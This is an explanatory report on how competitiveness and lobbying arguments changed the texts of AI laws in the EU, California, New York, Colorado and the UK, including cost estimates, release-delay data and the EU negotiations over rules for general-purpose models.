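# How competitiveness arguments shaped the final text of major AI laws

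## The laws, how they are made, and the provisions at issue

The European Commission published the first broad proposal for a law specifically on artificial intelligence in April 2021. Since then the European Union, California, New York and Colorado have enacted AI laws, and the United Kingdom has promised one but not introduced it. In each place companies, and sometimes governments, objected that strict rules would drive firms away, slow innovation or give a rival country the lead. These are competitiveness arguments, meaning claims that lawmakers should soften, delay or drop a rule because it would put a country's firms or economy at a disadvantage. The texts changed a good deal between first draft and law, and many of the changes loosened safety provisions, the clauses meant to prevent or limit harm from AI. It is hard to establish whether competitiveness arguments caused that loosening.

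### The laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have started in stages since, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in regulated products or for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, with extra duties for the most capable ones if they pose large-scale or "systemic" risk. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It moved the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

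The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the few companies that build these models, but the government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The state's AI Security Institute tests models with their makers' voluntary cooperation. In December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

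California has produced two bills on frontier AI, both by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of large models, and the firms that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in effect since January 2026. It mostly requires frontier developers, defined as companies that train models using more than a stated amount of computing power, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards.

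New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Like SB 53, the act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

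Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 created a duty of reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, according to the official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The act never took effect. Lawmakers delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

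The law firm Latham & Watkins distinguishes these two kinds of law by noting that SB 53 regulates the companies that develop frontier models, while Colorado's 2024 act regulated high-risk systems and their use. The EU Act does both. The difference affects who lobbies, because a frontier law binds a handful of very large companies, while a law on uses applies to any bank, landlord or employer with a screening tool.

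### Where a text can change

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member governments sit, then each adopt a position. Negotiators from all three bodies meet behind closed doors in a "trilogue" to reach a compromise, and Parliament and the Council vote on it. A government that dislikes a clause can press the Commission early, circulate an unofficial position paper (a "non-paper") among other governments, or hold out in the Council during the trilogue.

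The Omnibus went through all these stages in about eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but a dispute over the Act's list of regulated products delayed it, according to the legal-commentary site Mondaq (2026). Parliament approved its position on 16 June in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and final adoption followed on 8 July. The public sees little of a trilogue in progress, so evidence about who asked for what tends to come from leaks and comparing each side's opening position with the result.

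In the UK, the legislative process usually starts with the King's Speech, a list of planned bills that ministers write and the monarch reads out at the opening of a parliamentary session. A government with a Commons majority controls most of the timetable, and a bill that ministers leave out rarely becomes law. If a bill is never introduced, there are no drafts to compare, only the wording of promises. In the King's Speech of July 2024, Labour's manifesto pledge became a commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which Jones calls somewhat more tentative.

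British ministers can also add a clause to a bill already before Parliament. In October 2026 they added one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Select committees of MPs can only make recommendations. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

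A California bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one house, then the same in the other, and members can amend it at each step, sometimes very late. When the Assembly committee heard SB 53 on 11 September 2025, the version before it was only six days old (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025)). The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, so the vote count would not have predicted the narrowing that followed.

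The governor then signs or vetoes the whole bill. In 2026 the deadline was 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Legislators have 60 days, not counting joint recesses, to consider a veto, according to a California State Assembly daily file (2024). An override takes 27 votes in the 40-seat Senate, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), and two thirds of the Assembly. The Legislature has not overridden a veto in decades. Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to draft around the governor's likely objections, and the threat of a veto can change a bill before it reaches the governor.

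In New York, a bill's text can change after both houses have passed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislatures, described the process in June 2025, days after the RAISE Act passed. Lawmakers usually hold a bill until the governor asks for it, which can be in late December if the bill is controversial. The governor can then offer a chapter amendment, which means she signs the bill as passed on condition that lawmakers later pass a second bill with the changes she has negotiated. These changes range from technical fixes to ones that greatly weaken the bill, and Hochul has used chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven. No rule forces the legislature to pass the second bill, though no legislature has yet refused. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms, so the signed bill does not contain the law's final text.

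Colorado can pass a law in under two weeks. Lawmakers introduced the 2026 replacement on 1 May, adopted six amendments between 5 and 8 May, and held the final vote on 12 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The attorney general then writes detailed rules under the law, and lobbyists can try to influence those too.

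### Seven types of provision

Almost every provision in these laws that aims to prevent harm falls into one of seven types. In the examples below, a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and laws use the total number used to train a model as a rough measure of how powerful it is. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the New York fines.

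| Type | What it settles | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which companies, models or uses the law covers | SB 53's fullest duties apply above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| Duties to act safely | What a company must do, or not do, to prevent harm | Colorado's 2024 duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Colorado General Assembly |
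| Testing and outside audit | Who checks a system, and how independent the checker is | Under SB 53, large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| Incident reporting | Which accidents a company must report, to whom and how fast | 72 hours under the RAISE Act | Bot Mutiny |
| Liability and penalties | Who pays for a breach or a harm, and how much | RAISE Act fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Chip Dispatch |
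| Power to stop a model | Whether anyone can shut a model down or block its release | SB 1047's requirement that firms be able to turn off models they control | Los Angeles Times |
| Enforcing body | Which office receives reports, investigates and sues | A new office in New York's financial regulator, alongside the attorney general | EconoTimes |

Some provisions fit more than one type. A disclosure duty, for example, requires a company to publish or report something, but it can also replace a duty to act safely while demanding much less. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they handle catastrophic risk, but according to the committee's analysis, it sets no particular standard for what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that lawmakers know too little about a fast-changing technology to set good rules now, and that disclosure produces the evidence for better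 ones later. Even so, a draft that replaces "act safely" with "publish your plan" has a weaker safety duty than the draft before it.

The power to stop a model also comes in two forms. One is a developer's ability to shut down its own models, which SB 1047 would have required. The other is a regulator's larger power to forbid a release, and the British committee listed its absence among the ten gaps. Hochul said in September 2026 that New York could come to require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 53 contains whistleblower protection, which is not one of the seven types.

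### Labelling a change and its cause

Five labels cover what can happen to a provision between two versions of a text. A provision is *weakened* if it survives but binds fewer companies, requires less or carries a smaller penalty. It is *removed* if nothing in the later version serves the same purpose, and *postponed* if the duty remains but starts later. It is *kept* if the same people must do the same things by the same date, even if the wording changes. It is *strengthened* if it binds more companies, requires more or carries a larger penalty.

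Take an invented clause on new AI models that goes through three drafts.

| Part of the clause | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP (weakened) | Above 10^26 FLOP (kept) |
| Outside audit | Before each release, from 2027 | Before each release, from 2029 (postponed) | No audit (removed) |
| Accident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours (kept) | Within 24 hours (strengthened) |

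The label "the clause got weaker" would not cover the last row. The right label also depends on which versions are compared. SB 53 lost an audit requirement in the Assembly, so the audit provision counts as removed relative to the bill's earlier draft. But no US state directly regulated frontier developers the day before Newsom signed SB 53, so relative to the law then in force, nearly all of its provisions count as strengthened.

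How well a change can be tied to competitiveness is a separate judgement, with three grades. The link is *documented* if a decision-maker gave competitiveness as the reason and the text changed to match. In the invented case, this would apply if the committee chair told colleagues that start-ups would move abroad under the lower threshold, and raised the threshold. The link is *plausible* if the timing and the demand fit but nobody explained the change. This would apply if a trade association, citing foreign rivals, asked for a two-year delay to the audits and the next draft contained exactly two years. A competitiveness explanation is *unsupported* if the sponsor then drops the audits because the country has too few qualified auditors, and nobody had mentioned rivals or relocation in connection with them.

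### Why lobbying before a change does not prove that it caused the change

Companies lobby on nearly every AI bill, and nearly every bill changes, so some changes will follow lobbying even if lobbying did not cause them. Lobbyists also ask for many changes at once, so almost any softening of a bill will match a request from one of them.

Press accounts often report that one event followed another and leave readers to infer the cause. The summary of a report by Winshell (2025), *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, stated that SB 53 "was weakened after tech industry lobbying", which is accurate as a sequence. The Assembly committee's analysis is better evidence of cause because it states that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns". The record therefore shows that opponents influenced the bill, but not which of their concerns led to the changes. Opponents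 of a disclosure law may object to its cost, its vague definitions or the exposure of trade secrets without mentioning rival countries. Some of the changes the committee lists, such as keeping assessments of internally used models out of public view, look more like responses to confidentiality concerns. On this evidence alone, competitiveness is only a plausible cause of SB 53's narrowing.

Even written reasons are only indirect evidence of why politicians acted, because they may give the more presentable of two motives, whether or not that is competitiveness. After the SB 1047 veto, the state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), declared that the bill would have put California's place as a global innovation hub "at tremendous risk". Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, mentioned the state's leading AI companies and the danger of curtailing innovation, but he spent most of the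 letter objecting that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

Several causes can also lead to the same change. The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS (2026), describes greater competitiveness as an aim of the wider package to which the EU's Omnibus belonged. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), attributes the high-risk delay partly to problems with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Both can be true, and a package's stated aim does not establish the reason for each clause in it.

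Comparing versions can also miss an argument's influence. If drafters leave a clause out of the first version because they expect an outcry, the comparison will show no change even though the argument worked. Failed lobbying is easier to find, but it is easily overlooked. In Colorado, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between final rules and the start of obligations. Crenshaw (2026) complained in the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft still had a start date of 1 January 2027, but also credited the state with other revisions that industry had sought.

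## The competitiveness arguments and the evidence for them

The claim that an AI law will damage competitiveness can mean any of five things: firms will relocate, small firms cannot afford to comply, home companies will fall behind foreign ones, a rival state will take the lead, or developers will withhold their models from the country. Lobbying papers often fail to distinguish these claims, but they need different evidence and apply to different countries. A country with no frontier developer cannot lose the lead in frontier AI, though it may worry about losing access to other countries' models.

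Companies that make these arguments do not necessarily oppose regulation. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultations. All types of respondent, including businesses, supported some mandatory requirements. Businesses wanted laxer rules than other groups did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

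### Relocation

The relocation argument assumes that complying costs a firm more than moving would, and that moving frees the firm from the rule. ITIF (2021), a US technology-policy think tank, made this argument against the whole EU AI Act three months after the Commission proposed the law. It warned of "a brain drain of European entrepreneurs" to countries with fewer bureaucratic hurdles, and listed this among the costs it could not quantify.

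The second premise is weak for the EU, because the Act's duties depend on where a company sells its products. In its *Impact Assessment* (2021), the European Commission saw no reason for investment to leave. A Berlin company that moved to Boston would still have to comply to sell hiring software in Germany, and it would not have to comply for products it sold only in America even if it stayed in Berlin. But the Commission conceded that some high-risk products might become unprofitable in Europe, and that investment might shift towards uses the Act doesn't cover.

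This reply works for companies that want European customers, but less well for a founder who has yet to choose a first market and could start in the United States. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) says Europe loses skilled people to North America and Asia, but it also mentions a shortage of funding for growing companies. A founder's departure is therefore weak evidence against a particular rule unless other evidence links the departure to that rule.

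### Small firms and the cost of compliance

This argument assumes that much of the cost is fixed, so that a small firm has few products to spread it across, and that enough small firms build regulated systems for this to matter. In the EU, it has been used mainly against the high-risk duties, especially the requirement for a quality management system (a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products). Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, warned that the requirement could hold back start-ups that had to build such a system from scratch.

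Many of the figures in the dispute come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Commission. It estimates the cost of five duties for an average AI system, assumed to cost €170,000 to develop: €2,763 for training data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for providing information, €7,764 for human oversight, and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. The total is €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. The study projects that this total would be about 36% lower by 2025, because firms do some of the work anyway and would learn to do the rest more cheaply. A new quality management system would cost a further €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The estimates exclude outside legal advice, which a small firm may well need.

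The Commission's own estimate was much lower. The Commission excluded the costs of robustness and accuracy, reasoning that a company following normal practice already makes sure its product works, and assigned the cost of human oversight to the customer. That left about €10,800, which it cut by roughly a third to account for work that firms would do anyway. The resulting estimate was €6,000–7,000 per system, plus €3,000–7,500 where an outside body had to check the product. Assuming that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk, the Commission put the total at €100–500 million in 2025, with about €100 million more for verification. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on a version of the assessment with the same per-system figure.

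The best-known industry-side estimate is far higher. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced the results of a July 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF. It also put the cost to a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS, the Brussels institute that had led the Commission's study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment, when the main duties covered only high-risk systems.

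The Commission's assessment contains two forecasts of EU investment in AI. The higher one is €182 billion for 2021–2025, and 17% of that matches Mueller's headline figure. The other rows below use different assumptions, and all of them leave out the cost of a new quality management system.

| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Investment forecast | Reduction for work firms do anyway | Five-year cost |
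|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Higher | None | €30.9 billion |
| 100% | Lower | None | €13.4 billion |
| 10% | Higher | None | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Higher | 36% | €2.0 billion |
| 33% | Higher | 36% | €6.5 billion |

The share of AI systems that count as high-risk matters most, and nobody knew it in 2021. Mueller himself said that the debate depended on it, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The 33% in the last row is the share of start-ups that expected their systems to count as high-risk in a 2023 survey of more than a hundred EU start-ups, cited by the blog Tech Trenches. Start-ups may misjudge the law or differ from the wider market. Even so, €31 billion is not a defensible estimate for the law as proposed, because it treats every AI system as high-risk.

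The critics have a better case on individual small firms. Commission staff left out the cost of a quality management system on the grounds that most of the companies concerned already had one. That assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but a start-up selling hiring software may have no such system. By the Commission's own figures, the average small or medium-sized firm adds €174,000 of value a year, less than the lowest estimate for setting one up. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if existing firms already had these systems, the rules would favour them over newcomers. The Commission accepted that its support measures would not fully offset the costs for small firms, and that some might stay out of certain high-risk markets.

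Similar figures were cited again in the debate over the Omnibus. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) wrote that a 50-person company making AI for machinery or medical devices would face initial costs of €320,000–600,000, and that compliance could take up to 40% of a smaller firm's profits. She heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE and was arguing for later deadlines and looser treatment of those products. Her upper figure appears to be a sum of numbers from a German AI Association study, and half of it is an annual operating cost, not an initial one. The companies she was defending are also among the least likely to need a whole new quality management system, since they already have to follow strict product-safety rules.

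Her account of one abandoned project is more useful evidence. A manufacturer developed an AI camera to distinguish people from the animals that kept triggering its safety barriers at night, then dropped the project after looking at what the Act would require. The example comes from a lobbyist and concerns a single unnamed company, but it suggests that the Act could deter useful products before its high-risk duties applied.

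The Commission's later estimates measure the savings from loosening the rules. In November 2025 it expected the changes to the AI Act to save businesses at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025), which linked the figure to simpler documentation for smaller firms. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) instead attributes €222.75 million a year to ending companies' duty to train their staff in AI. If both figures come from the same calculation, almost none of the expected saving comes from the high-risk rules. Dropping one registration duty would save €148,500 a year in total. The Delors Centre mainly objects that the Commission counted savings but not new costs, such as those of companies that had already prepared for the original rules.

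### Falling behind foreign companies

This argument rests on the premise that a rule burdens home companies more than their foreign rivals. Foreign companies face the same legal duties when they sell in the EU, but the burden can still be heavier for European companies in practice, because a European start-up probably makes more of its sales in Europe than an American one does. France, Germany and Italy used a version of this argument in 2023 against binding rules for general-purpose models, and others have used it against the duties for high-risk systems.

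The most influential source for the competitiveness arguments is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus, Draghi's report highlighted that accumulated rules had sometimes harmed competitiveness. That supports simplifying EU law in general, but it does not show how much harm any one clause of the AI Act does. Bonefeld-Dahl also cites Draghi's call for up to €800 billion in extra investment a year, which points to a shortage of capital as another reason for Europe's competitive position. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act overregulation but still judges the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real", despite the talk of competitiveness around them.

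The gap predates the Commission's proposal for the Act, which weakens the claim that AI rules created it. The Commission's 2021 assessment cited 2019 research showing that the share of companies using AI at scale was 16% lower in the EU than in the United States. The Act could still widen the gap, but loosening it might not help European firms. The Delors Centre argues that looser rules may entrench foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate.

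### Losing the lead to a rival state

In American debates, the rival is usually China. The argument assumes that a rule would appreciably slow leading domestic developers, that the rival's developers would not slow down too, and that keeping the lead matters more than the harm the rule would prevent. It is used mainly against duties on frontier developers and any power to block a release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the US federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it is concerned that such regulation chills development.

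The EU cost estimates cannot be used to test the race argument, because they measure the cost of compliance per product, while the argument depends on how many months a rule delays a handful of developers. Publishing a required safety framework takes some staff time, but a regulator with the power to hold back a model could delay it for months. The argument is therefore much stronger against that power than against disclosure requirements.

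According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the argument hardly fits the United Kingdom, which hosts no frontier laboratory. British opponents of regulation tend to worry about access instead.

### Withholding models

A developer will withhold a model from a country if complying with its rules would cost more than the developer would earn there. The threat to withhold a model is therefore most believable in smaller markets, and against duties that apply before release, such as mandatory testing. British ministers have used this threat to explain why the country has no frontier AI law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warned that overly strict rules could deny people the technology's benefits while doing little to reduce global risk. It still favoured tailored rules for frontier AI, aligned with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. A developer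 that already meets those requirements would have little extra reason to avoid Britain.

Many AI products have launched late in Europe. A commentary in Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video tool Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features, and blamed European law for all the delays. An op-ed from the Saudi non-profit FII Institute (2026) cited a survey in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays. Neither source establishes which law was responsible. According to Euronews (2026), the laws usually blamed are the AI Act, data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms.

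In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compared their availability in the EU and UK with that in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

| GovAI's finding | EU | UK |
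|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays to the model ranked most capable at the time | One, of 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

Of the 68 delays and non-releases, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a lack of computing power or language support. Regulation therefore appears to delay or prevent some releases. But where the public source is the company's own explanation, the company has an interest in blaming the regulator.

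The UK had no AI statute in those years but still missed or waited for 7% of releases, so such a law cannot explain the British cases. GovAI found that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributed the EU's higher rate of missed or delayed releases to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

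This does not rule out later effects from the AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The figures also cannot show what would happen if a country required approval before every release. However, they provide little support for the claim that any AI law will reduce a country's access. Smith cited the 7% figure in October 2026 to argue against the proposed British power to inspect AI companies, but it was evidence of friction from existing law, mostly on data protection.

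Governments can also cut off access to AI models for reasons unrelated to the importing country's rules. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its public model Fable and the restricted version of its Mythos model. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that British users lost access in June 2026, along with everyone else. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

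GovAI's study uses the whole United States as its baseline, so it cannot show whether developers have withheld models from California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It also does not track where companies put their headquarters or staff. The claim that SB 53 would drive developers away needs separate evidence, either a model offered in other states but not in California or a relocation that a company attributed to the law.

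### The case that rules help

The opposite argument is that regulation increases demand. The Commission reasoned in 2021 that customers would buy more AI if they could rely on enforceable safeguards, and that suppliers would invest more if they knew what was lawful. Small firms might gain most, because they lack an established reputation and a legal department. A single EU law would also spare them from having to follow different national laws, which the Commission thought likely if it did nothing.

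The argument that regulation can increase demand for AI is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on costs. The Commission acknowledged that the overall effect on innovation depended on whether greater demand outweighed the added cost, but it did not estimate that demand. It cited a forecast that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national action. That forecast covers a broader framework than the AI Act and cannot be used to judge whether a particular duty is worth its cost. A UK government analysis also argued that counting only compliance costs misses market effects such as changes in consumer trust.

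Legal certainty also depends on timing, because rules that take effect before standards and guidance are ready can leave firms unsure how to comply. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, welcomed the delay to parts of the AI Act because firms needed both before they could start complying, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025).

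The other counter-argument is that developers may adopt a market's rules everywhere if the market is too valuable to leave. This is known as the Brussels effect, and a 2022 paper by Siegmann and Anderljung applied it to AI. Home firms would then lose little ground to foreign rivals, which would be following the same rules. The Commission estimated that the EU made up about a fifth of the world AI market and thought modest compliance costs were very unlikely to keep the technology out. *From Turing to Tomorrow* considers such an effect more likely for EU rules than for British ones, so a British law that went well beyond the EU's would carry a greater risk of losing models than the same law in the EU.

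## How three governments' objections changed the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. It regulated AI by use, so a company selling a hiring tool would have had duties, but the developer of the language model inside it would not. The Act that became law in 2024 covers general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with a code of conduct, partly because they wanted Europe to have its own AI developers. The binding rules stayed, but the final safety duties apply to far fewer developers than those the Parliament had adopted.

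### From the high-risk label to Article 28b

Lawmakers first considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk because customers could put them to high-risk uses. OpenAI opposed this before it had released ChatGPT. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three of the company's employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", though customers might use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work.

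Microsoft and Google made much the same case, that the strictest duties should fall on companies that choose to apply AI to a high-risk task. This argument is about who can best control a risk, and its merit doesn't depend on whether a country has foreign rivals. Competitiveness played a minor part. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials left the June meeting thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation" that could affect innovation.

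The Council adopted its position in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. It applied some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes, but left the Commission to set the details in a later legal act. A provider could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) links the deferral to intense lobbying by large technology companies. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, and the documents it has obtained through freedom-of-information requests are stronger evidence than its conclusions.

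In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. A company that substantially modified a general-purpose system would also have taken on high-risk duties, according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023). Voss objected that the label would cover many activities that were "not risky at all". Members of the Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI that month, which Corporate Europe Observatory says was the peak of the lobbying. Two-thirds of the AI meetings they reported in 2023 were with companies and trade associations.

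By June the Parliament had replaced the label with a separate list of duties for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The amendment OpenAI had opposed was gone, and the company told Time that it supported the separate category. Lobbying plausibly contributed to this change. Competitiveness arguments are a weaker explanation, since neither Voss's objection nor most of OpenAI's white paper depended on them.

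The new list, Article 28b (European Parliament, 2024), was still demanding, and it applied to every foundation model, including those released under free and open-source licences. Before release, a developer had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to check its training data for bias, make the model predictable and secure, reduce energy use, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to safeguard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

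Article 28b was less strict about outside checks than the later dispute suggests. It mentions independent experts twice, both times after "such as", as one appropriate way to assess a model, so a developer could probably have complied without them.

### What companies wanted changed

In May 2023, shortly before the Parliament's vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In an open letter, 150 European companies warned that developers of foundation models would face "disproportionate compliance costs" and that a "critical productivity gap" would open between Europe and the United States.

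American companies lobbied national governments with detailed redrafts. Meta sent them a 134-page table with its own wording beside the three institutions' versions. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (11 September 2023) asked negotiators to place responsibility for reducing risk "at the right level within the technology stack". Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the specific requests included deleting the references to independent experts and exempting models that were not on the market. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to summarise copyrighted training data. The US government suggested in a non-paper that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

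By October 2023 the trilogue was considering a compromise with tiers of duties. The Parliament backed it, as did Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments. The top tier would have covered "very capable foundation models" whose abilities went beyond the state of the art. Their developers would have needed a strong plan for reducing risk, regular outside vetting and independent audits. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten providers would fall into this tier.

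Microsoft had already adapted its position by the time the plan became public. In a position paper dated 13 October, four days earlier, the company asked governments to regulate only the most capable category of models. Google asked them to reject the top tier altogether.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the non-paper

The compromise broke down because France, which hoped to build its own AI industry, opposed it. France's leading prospect was Mistral AI, a start-up that launched in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who had helped initiate the 150-company letter. While in office in 2022, he had called for more regulation, even if that meant having different rules from America's. As an adviser to Mistral, he wrote that the rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European language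 models.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes a dinner at which President Emmanuel Macron hosted the start-ups Mistral and Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that leaders at the top of the French state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before.

The German start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, twelve times between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by the watchdog LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI models but not the models themselves. The German government took up this argument. In October the economy minister, Robert Habeck, met French and Italian officials and industry representatives, and called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes him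 linking Europe's "future competitiveness" to its success in developing AI.

These records show that the two companies had access and that at least one government had a competitiveness motive, but not that the companies changed the governments' minds. Habeck's ministry had wanted a higher profile in AI since at least April 2023, when an internal memo recommended seeking one. A government that wants a national AI industry has its own reasons to object to rules for AI developers.

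On 10 November the trilogue deadlocked, and on 18 November the three governments circulated their non-paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose systems and their uses, because they argued that the risks lay in applications of the technology. Developers of the underlying models would follow a code of conduct instead of legal rules. They would publish technical data sheets, often called model cards, describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines.

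The three governments proposed a code with no penalties at first. A sanctions regime would follow only after systematic breaches of the code and an analysis of what had gone wrong, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", which is close to a contradiction, because a company that broke the code would have faced no immediate consequence.

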